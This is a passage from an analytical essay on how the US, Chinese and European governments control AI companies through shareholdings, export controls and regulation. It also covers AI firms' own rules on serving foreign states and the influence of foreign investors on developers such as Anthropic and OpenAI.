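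| Emergency powers | First place in the queue, or compulsory supply | Its owners, its managers and its payment |
| Shareholding | Part of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them | Day-to-day management |
| Board or party presence | Early knowledge of plans and a voice in them | Day-to-day management, with less privacy |
| Outright ownership | The last word on everything | Whatever the government delegates |

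Procurement is a weak means of control because a company can decline to sell, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon dispute. But a large customer can still influence the models that others buy. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a June memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure the AI they use is robust, steerable and controllable. A supplier that changes its model to meet this standard may well sell the changed model to other customers.

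Governments can require AI developers to disclose what they are doing, or to get permission before they do it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how disclosure could grow into licensing. Developers would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as companies already do before launching a rocket. Belfield would enforce this by denying large numbers of advanced chips to any developer that refused oversight. That could stop a new training run, but not the use of models people have already downloaded.

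The main American emergency power is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Belfield notes that the act mostly makes companies fill government orders before others. Using it to strip the limits from a model would have been much less familiar. The original 1950 act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president would therefore probably need a new law to take over an AI company against its will.

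The order of the table is only rough, because the size of a shareholding is a poor measure of the control it gives. A golden share is a small state shareholding with special rights, such as a veto or a board seat. A 1 percent golden share can give a government more say than 10 percent of the ordinary shares.

### China's methods

The Chinese state has used golden shares mostly to supervise media. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A fund linked to the internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. These arrangements give officials an early say over what the platforms show. It is less clear that they help officials direct AI research, which may happen in other parts of the same companies.

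The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and Chinese law requires companies to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, party committees take part in major decisions. In private companies they have no such formal power and mostly pass on policy, recruit members and organise study sessions. Their influence probably depends on who sits on them, since a committee led by a senior manager can find out nearly anything about the company.

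In its campaign against large technology companies in 2020–21, China used ordinary licensing and competition powers, with little visible use of golden shares or party committees. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech. Days later regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, that of Ma's finance company, Ant Group. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York that June, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. Within days regulators ordered app stores to remove its main app. These powers were enough because officials could use them suddenly and no court was likely to stop them.

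Beijing later eased off. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of private entrepreneurs that included Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The state had shown that it could ruin a company's plans within a week, but it still needed these companies for economic growth and to compete with the United States.

Some controls apply to people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports, though it is unclear whether the company was acting on official orders. If the reports are right, these limits help keep people from taking what they know abroad, which a seat on the board cannot do.

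The newest tool is an export control. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ban would cover, for example, the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the stated reason is national security, including concern about misuse.

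AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a programming interface. In this respect the draft is milder than the American order of June, which cut foreigners off from models that Anthropic ran as a service. Technology already released as open source is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. But even a simple licence could give the ministry a say in whether Moonshot AI publishes its next open-weight model. EconoTimes's *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out.

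### What Chinese companies want for themselves

Even Segal, who sees the party as firmly in command, notes that the interests of companies and the state sometimes differ. Chips are the clearest example. The state wants Chinese developers to buy Chinese chips, while developers want the chips that work best. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's processors, but that DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's after technical problems. It also reported that the internet regulator had told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, which suggests that the companies did not already prefer domestic ones.

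Companies also help write the rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that policy researchers at platform companies, along with academics, journalists and mid-level officials, helped shape China's early regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The initial push came from the Communist Party's long-standing worry about online content. So the party seems to have chosen the subject, and the companies had some influence over the details.

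Regulation can be quite friendly to business. In *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues that China's AI rules give the public little protection and mainly serve to inform and coordinate the industry, and she treats them largely as a way of enabling AI companies. In *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial* ("How technology is redrawing the world order"), Bradford (2026) finds a conflict between two official aims. Censorship narrows the material that developers can train on, but the party also regards powerful AI as a strategic priority. If a company can present a restriction as a threat to that priority, officials must take its argument seriously, much as American officials must when companies bring up China.

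### The US government becomes a shareholder

For decades the US government rarely owned shares in healthy companies. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to the company. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent at a fixed price if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business.

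That same month Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a stronger chip, the H200, for a 25 percent cut. These fees are hard to reconcile with the purpose of export controls, since they do not make a chip less useful to a rival's army. They also gave the government a financial interest in sales it had earlier blocked on security grounds.

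*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) lists further US government holdings in US Steel, GlobalFoundries and several mining and quantum computing companies. The US Steel holding is a golden share that the government demanded before it let a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. The share lets the government veto moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad, so it gives Washington more control than its much larger stake in Intel does.

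### The proposals for public stakes in AI

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan for the public to own half of the big AI companies. Sam Altman then asked to meet him and said he also wanted the public to hold shares, though not 50 percent. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) also quotes Trump as saying that AI could become "almost" a partnership with the American public. According to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), no legal mechanism for such a stake existed at the time.

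Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in receipts that work in AI services, AI data centres or advanced robotics. An independent commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful, his Senate office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, says it would permanently fix the public's stake at 50 percent and override company bylaws on issuing new shares.

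If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion, so most of the money would presumably come from established companies such as Nvidia. Sanders's office says the fund could pay every American $1,000 a year, which comes to about $340 billion, or 5 percent of the fund's value. If the stake must stay at 50 percent, the fund could not raise this money by selling shares, and Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to make a profit.

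OpenAI's own idea was a tenth of the size. In early July the Financial Times reported that the company might give the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42 billion at the June valuation, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, and the report came days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, dates the start of the talks to more than a year before June, so the idea cannot have originated as an attempt to win goodwill after the delay.

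Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) identifies a conflict of interest: a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever it limited one of the company's models. A 2 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the government about $850 million, which is small for a national budget. But Axios also mentions that the shares could go into "Trump accounts", savings accounts for children. Millions of parents could then see the balance drop after a safety decision, and a politician would probably care more about that than about the budget.

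Zuckerman likewise suspects that a fund would protect AI companies from regulation and competition. The usual model is Norway's oil fund, which holds over $2 trillion, but that comparison supports his suspicion. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government does not regulate most of the companies it partly owns.

The proposals seem to have stalled. The fund was still an idea when Zuckerman wrote in late August. By early December, the US government had apparently taken no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Sanders's bill had apparently not become law.

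### Self-policing and the task force

On 29 September the administration chose something much weaker, a voluntary accord that Trump signed with Amodei, Musk and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text allows that these steps might later become law. The reported terms included no shares for the public.

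Five days later Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as joint leader. The other members include Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and the head of the federal personnel office, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). The Pentagon and the personnel office had cut off their use of Claude earlier in the year. Trump gave the group the job of coordinating federal policy and talking to companies, consumers and religious organisations. His announcement did not mention any new legal powers.

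In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a shift in June from letting companies act freely to a "custodial" stance, citing Executive Order 14409 and the memorandum on national security. This fits the events of June and July well, but by autumn the administration was relying on companies' promises again.

### Control through rules in Europe and the American states

The European Union (EU) controls AI companies almost entirely through law. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Altman once suggested that OpenAI might stay out of the EU because of its regulations, but withdrew the threat within days. Anu Bradford concludes that OpenAI's sovereignty amounts to the freedom to stay out of a market. But the EU also has a lot to lose, and Bradford reports that it has begun simplifying its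 AI rules to help its economy.

California is in a different position because most of the leading American developers are based there. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. These laws mostly require disclosure. The states do not control exports or the military, and Congress could override their AI laws, as the industry has repeatedly asked it to do.

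### The dispute over nationalisation

Half ownership with a permanent veto over major decisions comes close to nationalisation. Sanders's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* argues for it on grounds of accountability, since voters can't remove the head of OpenAI the way they can remove a president. It argues that if AI is going to transform human life, a handful of very rich people should not decide how, and that the public should have equal representation on the companies' boards.

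Belfield thinks a national project could best protect models from theft, because a state can impose strict physical, digital and personnel security. When he wrote in 2024, no company met the third of the research institute RAND's five security levels, which is roughly the level needed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. States are vulnerable to theft too. The US National Security Agency lost some of its hacking tools, and criminals used one of them in the worldwide WannaCry attack of 2017.

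The best argument against a national project is that it would give the most capable AI to a government that already commands the army and the police. Belfield warns that a government could misuse such a project to undermine democracy. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to drop its limits on mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own lawyers, but a government that owned it could have replaced Amodei.

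Opponents also expect the state to slow AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned against nationalisation and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax", as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Segal is more careful. He thinks Washington could slow innovation and lead foreign partners to distrust American AI if it oversteps or politicises its relations with the companies. People who think AI is advancing too fast may see slower innovation as a benefit.

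Belfield considers full nationalisation very unlikely in any case. Paying the market price for the companies would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring lawsuits and fierce opposition. It would also hurt the stock market, since technology companies make up about a third of the value of the main American share index. He prefers a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the companies train frontier models together at guarded sites. He ranks the three kinds of project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

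| Who runs the project | Ranked 1 for | Ranked 2 for | Ranked 3 for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Feasibility | Avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse by its owners | Legitimacy, security against theft, preventing accidents |
| One national government | Security against theft | Legitimacy, preventing accidents, feasibility | Avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse by its owners |
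| US-led allies and companies | Legitimacy, preventing accidents, avoiding a race, keeping the peace, resisting misuse by its owners | Security against theft | Feasibility |

The ranks for private and national projects both add up to 16, so Belfield's table gives no reason to nationalise if the criteria are weighted equally. The allied project has a better total of 10 and comes last only on feasibility, but its other advantages depend on someone being able to set it up. The ranks also don't show how large the differences between the projects are.

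The allied project's advantages depend on the allies having real influence over its decisions. Yet Belfield expects the US government to make those decisions, while allies and companies would be consulted and have the right to leave. The allies' threat to leave would give them some influence, because the Netherlands and Taiwan hold essential parts of the chip supply chain. The plan looks harder to carry out than it did in 2024, because the June order cut off citizens of allied countries along with everyone else.

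Governments seem able to get most of what supporters of nationalisation want without owning AI companies. A licensing law would let elected governments stop a dangerous release, and intelligence agencies can help companies guard their models. Ownership would add the most if competition itself were the danger, because a single American project could slow down without losing customers to another American company, though it would still face competition from China.

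### Are the two models converging?

The US and Chinese governments are using increasingly similar tools to control their AI companies. Both now hold golden shares and treat AI models as something to control at the border, and both have meetings at which the head of state tells technology executives what the country expects of them. However, the size of their shareholdings is a poor measure of this convergence, because a larger stake doesn't necessarily bring more control. The US holds 9.9 percent of Intel and China holds 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary, but only the Chinese stake came with a board seat.

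A better measure is how often a company can refuse its government and keep its position. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued, and won most of its case in one court but lost in another. No Chinese technology company tried anything similar in 2020–21, and Alibaba publicly accepted its fine. By this measure the United States and China still differ greatly, although they were closer during the weeks of the June order, when Anthropic protested but obeyed.

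Counting refusals misses companies that comply because they expect to lose. The count would omit OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 and a Chinese developer that drops a plan after a telephone call. If the US government took voting shares and a board seat in a frontier developer, more disagreements would be settled in the boardroom, where courts and voters rarely see them. Such a stake would be a much stronger sign of convergence than another passive stake like the one in Intel.

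## Do AI companies have foreign policies of their own?

In the disputes of 2026, American AI companies were mostly at odds with their own government. They also deal with dozens of foreign governments and need rules for this. A company's foreign policy is its set of standing rules about which governments, countries and state-linked users it serves, refuses, exposes or courts.

A company with such rules may just be following its home state rather than acting independently. Its conduct can relate to the state's policy in four ways. The law may require what the company does. The company may do more than the law requires without its government objecting. There may be no rule from either the company or the state, in which case the company serves anyone who can pay. Or the company may act against its government's wishes, which is the best evidence of independence.

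### Countries and owners

The simplest rule is a list of countries a company won't serve. Companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had no access to Anthropic's commercial services even before September 2025, and ChatGPT was unavailable in China too, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). US sanctions leave American companies almost no choice about Iran and North Korea. But no American law generally forbade selling chatbot subscriptions to ordinary Chinese firms, so the companies went further than the law required by excluding China. They probably lost little revenue, because China would hardly have admitted chatbots that didn't follow its censorship rules.

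On 4 September 2025 Anthropic began restricting access to its services by ownership as well as location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported country, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. A 50–50 joint venture with a Chinese company is below that threshold, but Anthropic could still exclude it if the Chinese partner had control.

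Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, even if their managers would rather not. It also worried that these companies would train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, and compete with American companies. The second worry is commercial as well as strategic. The ownership test seems to have been new. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes Anthropic's policy as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but that can't be quite right if ChatGPT was already unavailable there.

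Later that month the US Commerce Department issued a similar 50 percent rule for companies owned by firms on its export blacklist, then suspended it in November as part of a trade truce with China. Anthropic had called for strong export controls when it announced its own rule, so when Trump cleared the H200 chip for China in December, the company wanted stricter controls than the US government did. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has aims of its own, although a wish to hold back Chinese competitors would explain it too.

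### Users who work for a state

Companies also ban users they link to a state, and publish reports about them. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had closed accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign (*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*). The Russian operators ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian campaign's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The Iranian operators invented journalists.

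To link an account to a state, a company first looks at evidence such as login locations, languages, working hours and the requests themselves. It then looks for the results in public, such as a picture edited with ChatGPT and later posted on X. None of this proves that a government gave the orders. The best clue is often the operators' own internal reports. The Russian operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A user whom OpenAI associated with Chinese law enforcement also used it to edit status reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Operators have reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors, so such reports are better evidence of who the operators are than of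 what they achieved.

OpenAI often says that an account is in Russia without claiming that the Russian government controls it. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for instance, describes accounts "originating in Russia" that promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel.

Outsiders can study the fake articles and websites, but they can't see the operators' logins or requests. OpenAI has good reasons to keep these private, since publishing them would expose other people's data and teach operators what to avoid. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that some operators use several companies' models. A competitor can therefore sometimes check part of OpenAI's account, but everyone else mostly has to trust the company.

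A company's reporting on foreign influence is uncomfortable when the company has a stake in the subject. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts, likely from China, that joined American debates about AI, and it reproduces an altered picture of a data centre. OpenAI benefits if opposition to data centres looks foreign. The report may well be accurate, but the opposition is so widespread that a few fake accounts cannot explain much of it.

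AI companies mostly expose operations by adversaries of the United States, but there are exceptions. According to Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI's first report on influence operations included one based in Israel. Google (2025) named state-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran and China, and Tom's Hardware notes that it has also reported propaganda work by actors from Saudi Arabia, an American partner. These exceptions suggest that the companies don't simply follow Washington in choosing whom to expose, though exposing an American agency would be a much harder test of their independence.

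No American law seems to require these reports, but the US government is becoming more involved in them. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to share its threat intelligence with government partners before publishing it. This gives officials a chance to ask for changes, whether or not they do.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian and two other outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. On 25 September Microsoft shut off some of the storage and AI services that the Israeli defence ministry had bought for the unit.

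In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. He said it does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers used Microsoft's own financial records, emails and other documents. They found evidence for parts of the Guardian's story. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out without breaking its privacy promises.

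A defence ministry with a cloud contract evidently gets more privacy than a propagandist with a ChatGPT account. OpenAI knew more about the propagandists than outsiders did, while Microsoft knew less about the ministry than the journalists did. The ministry's greater privacy is understandable, because other governments would be alarmed if Microsoft searched a ministry's files. But it may make companies' rules hardest to enforce against their largest state customers, a problem Anthropic also had with the Pentagon.

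The withdrawal probably did not hurt Unit 8200 much. The unit seems to have moved the data within days of the Guardian's article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies, but Smith had said the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

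US law did not require Microsoft to withdraw, and American policy on Israel was not obviously moving toward such a requirement. There is no sign that the US government objected when Microsoft did so.

Google and Amazon also have Israeli cloud contracts, which reportedly required them to sidestep some legal orders. A Google spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* (2025) denied that Google would evade its legal duties to the United States or any other country. If the report was right, Israel tried to negotiate protection from other states' courts, which suggests it thought those states had power over the companies.

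### Courting governments

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It offered governments local data centres, a version of ChatGPT for their citizens and a joint fund for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate. RTÉ reported that eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, on very different terms. Estonia got an education product for its secondary schools, while Norway and the United Arab Emirates got data centres with OpenAI as the first customer.

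OpenAI made these offers "in coordination with the US government". In a document on the programme's security, it says it consults the American officials who oversee export controls. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI thanks Trump for making the Emirati deal possible. A US Commerce Department export programme supports the agreement with Chile that OpenAI announced in November 2026. The Chilean deal may have little effect, since it is non-binding and sets no investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). Still, OpenAI's diplomacy is hard to separate from American trade promotion.

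OpenAI says that the programme spreads "democratic AI", which among other things should prevent governments from using AI to amass control. Yet its first partner was the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, and OpenAI also lists Kazakhstan and Jordan as participants in its education programme. American law does not forbid such partnerships, and OpenAI evidently has no rule against them. OpenAI is more candid in its principles for national security work, published in July 2026, where it accepts that some American allies and partners don't meet a democratic test. In those cases, it says, strategic alignment may count but should not be decisive on its own.

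Meta has a similar list for military and security uses of Llama, its open-weight model. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) adds France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the EU to a list that already included the United States and its closest intelligence partners. Meta would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". Meta gives the allies on the list permission and some technical help, but it can't stop anyone else from obtaining an open-weight model.

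When a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI publishes an open-weight model, it makes the model available to every country at once and cannot later choose which ones use it. Until Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026, neither the company nor Chinese law seemed to address which countries could use its models. xAI publishes less about its rules than OpenAI does, but it also courts governments. In December 2025 it announced a plan with El Salvador for its chatbot, Grok, to tutor more than a million pupils.

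### Who could use Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and chose who could have it. The first recipients, roughly 50 companies that Nolan (2026) describes as large technology and cybersecurity firms, used the model to look for flaws in their own software under the name Project Glasswing. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Organisations left out of the project faced the risk that attackers would get a similar model before they did.

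No law specified which governments Anthropic should give access to its Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, while Germany's cybersecurity agency only had conversations about how it worked, according to The Decoder. American officials wanted access despite the Pentagon's blacklist, as reported in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

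Anthropic soon planned to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120. The White House opposed this, citing security and a shortage of compute (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). An Anthropic spokesperson denied that compute was a constraint but described the talks as collaborative (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). On 2 June, only after several weeks of work with the US government and others, the company announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), about twice the number the White House had resisted.

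The European Union waited longer. Anthropic reportedly held that it needed clearance from Washington before giving any foreign government access, and senior European officials flew to San Francisco to argue for it, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, but the export order withdrew it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). European officials had spent weeks lobbying a company that could not guarantee them access. In the meantime, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

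An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that before the June order, the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It is unclear whether this request came before or after the release on 9 June. The models had been available for only three days when the order came.

In September Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before release, while letting comparable American bodies test it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so the industry as a whole had not turned away from Britain, though some people saw Anthropic's decision as a sign of growing protectionism among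 American developers. One withheld model also doesn't establish that Anthropic has a standing rule.

### Stricter than Washington, but rarely more generous

| Choice | Relation to home-state policy | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes Iran and North Korea | Required by law | No dispute |
| Anthropic bars majority Chinese-owned companies | Ahead of the law | No known objection |
| OpenAI and Google expose state-linked users | Ahead of the law | No known objection |
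| Microsoft withdraws services from Unit 8200 | Ahead of the law | No known objection from Washington |
| OpenAI courts foreign governments | Ahead of the law | Active American support |
| OpenAI supplies education tools to Kazakhstan and Jordan | Silent where the law is silent | No known objection |
| Moonshot AI publishes its weights to the world | Silent where the law is silent | Beijing drafts export controls |
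| Anthropic plans to add 70 companies to Mythos Preview | Against the government's wishes | A larger expansion after talks |
| Anthropic declines to pause Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Against the government's wishes | An export order |

American AI companies have been fairly free to turn away foreign customers their government would let them serve, but much less free to serve those it wants them to refuse. This is probably because an export control can stop a sale overnight, while the US government has no equally quick legal way to force one. Musk's refusal to switch on Starlink near Crimea also fits this pattern. Refusing the US government itself is riskier, as Anthropic's limits on military use showed.

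Open-weight models are an exception, since no order can recall them.

The many cases in which a company agrees with its government are hard to interpret. OpenAI may coordinate with Washington because it shares Washington's aims, or because it needs export licences for its foreign data centres. OpenAI writes that its duty is to all of humanity and that its interests are broader than any one government's. That claim would be more convincing if the company had kept a foreign commitment after Washington came to oppose that commitment. Anthropic has at least been stricter with Chinese customers than its government was, but this was an easy way to differ because the company already wanted to contain China.

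### The right to choose

The people harmed by these decisions mostly have no say in them. Neither a Singaporean engineer whose employer has a Chinese parent company nor a hospital left out of Project Glasswing can remove Amodei from office. OpenAI accepts much of this objection. It notes that it is not elected and argues that accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it therefore supports laws on the riskiest military uses.

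But a supplier cannot avoid choosing. Once Microsoft had evidence against Unit 8200, continuing the service would also have been a decision. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have helped attackers, while withholding it entirely would have left thousands of flaws in place. A company could try to stay neutral by promising to serve every customer its home government allows, but that would leave the choice to the US government, which Germans and Chileans did not elect either.

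This reply shows that companies must choose, but they should still choose fairly. They could at least publish their rules in advance, give reasons and let someone check the evidence. Anthropic's ownership rule meets this standard quite well, since most customers can tell whether their ownership is over the 50 percent threshold. Its selection of partners for Mythos Preview does worse. Anthropic explained that, for most partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people, but not why it admitted one such organisation before another.

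OpenAI plans to apply its national security principles like a common-law court, building up "case law" from one decision to the next, but it promises to share those precedents only within the company. Court precedents restrain judges partly because the losing side's lawyers can read them, whereas a government that OpenAI turned down could not read the company's precedents. For threat reports, a company could confidentially show the underlying evidence to an independent evaluator, much as Anthropic let METR examine its research. The evaluator could then say whether the evidence supports the attribution without publishing anyone's requests.

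Legislation would give some of these choices more authority, but mainly among voters in the country that passed it. If Congress had ordered the June suspension, Americans would have had better reason to accept it, but the Europeans who lost access would still have had no vote.

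## Does foreign investment divide the loyalties of AI companies?

State funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have bought shares in American frontier AI developers, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is one of OpenAI's largest owners. If these owners could steer the developers, it would be a mistake to count the developers' models as American power.

### Who owns what

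Anthropic's shareholders are the easiest to trace because the company has gone public. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). GIC, one of Singapore's two big state investors, had invested more than $4.5 billion and owned about 1 percent of the company in October (The Business Times, *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC*, 2026). Its stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price (EconoTimes, *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO*, 2026).

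Funding announcements usually name the investors but omit how much each one paid. GIC, a Singaporean state investor, published the announcement of Anthropic's May 2026 round, which lists Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX (GIC 2026). Qatar's state fund joined an earlier round in September 2025. American securities rules generally require disclosure only for investors who hold more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, so a prospectus can leave out smaller stakes.

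| Foreign holder | Developer | Known holding | Who chooses the developer's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | About 1 percent | A trust and the founders |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi), Temasek (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Undisclosed | A trust and the founders |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | About 13 percent, after a February 2026 commitment that brought its total to $64.6 billion | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
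| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Undisclosed | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026 | About 0.25 percent, from a $3 billion investment in xAI | Elon Musk, through his majority of the votes |

None of these investors is known to have a seat on a developer's board.

### Votes, information and dependence

Foreign investors could gain influence over an AI company through votes, access to information, or the company's dependence on them for something it will need later.

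Outside investors' votes give them almost no control over Anthropic. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single founders' share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. That vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). A foreign fund could therefore buy every ordinary share and still not choose a single director. GIC's 1 percent of the stock gives it about 0.7 percent of the general vote if all its shares are ordinary.

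Less is publicly known about what information investors receive. Large investors in private companies often receive financial reports that outsiders don't see, and some may send an observer to board meetings. In *'IPO and beyond'*, Chong (2026) reports that GIC describes its partnership with Anthropic as more than financial backing. GIC has also invested in a venture that helps companies use Claude, but that would not require knowing how Anthropic trains its models.

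A company can depend on foreign investors even without a contract, because if it expects to raise money again, it has a reason not to annoy the people who could supply it. Data centres abroad create a similar dependence on the host government, which can also cut off their electricity. OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi is the best-known example.

American suppliers have far more of this kind of leverage over Anthropic than foreign funds do. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted, and Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion towards the rent on its chips (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). Anthropic also made about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through cloud companies' marketplaces (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). If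 investors divide Anthropic's loyalties, Amazon and Google probably do so more than Singapore does.

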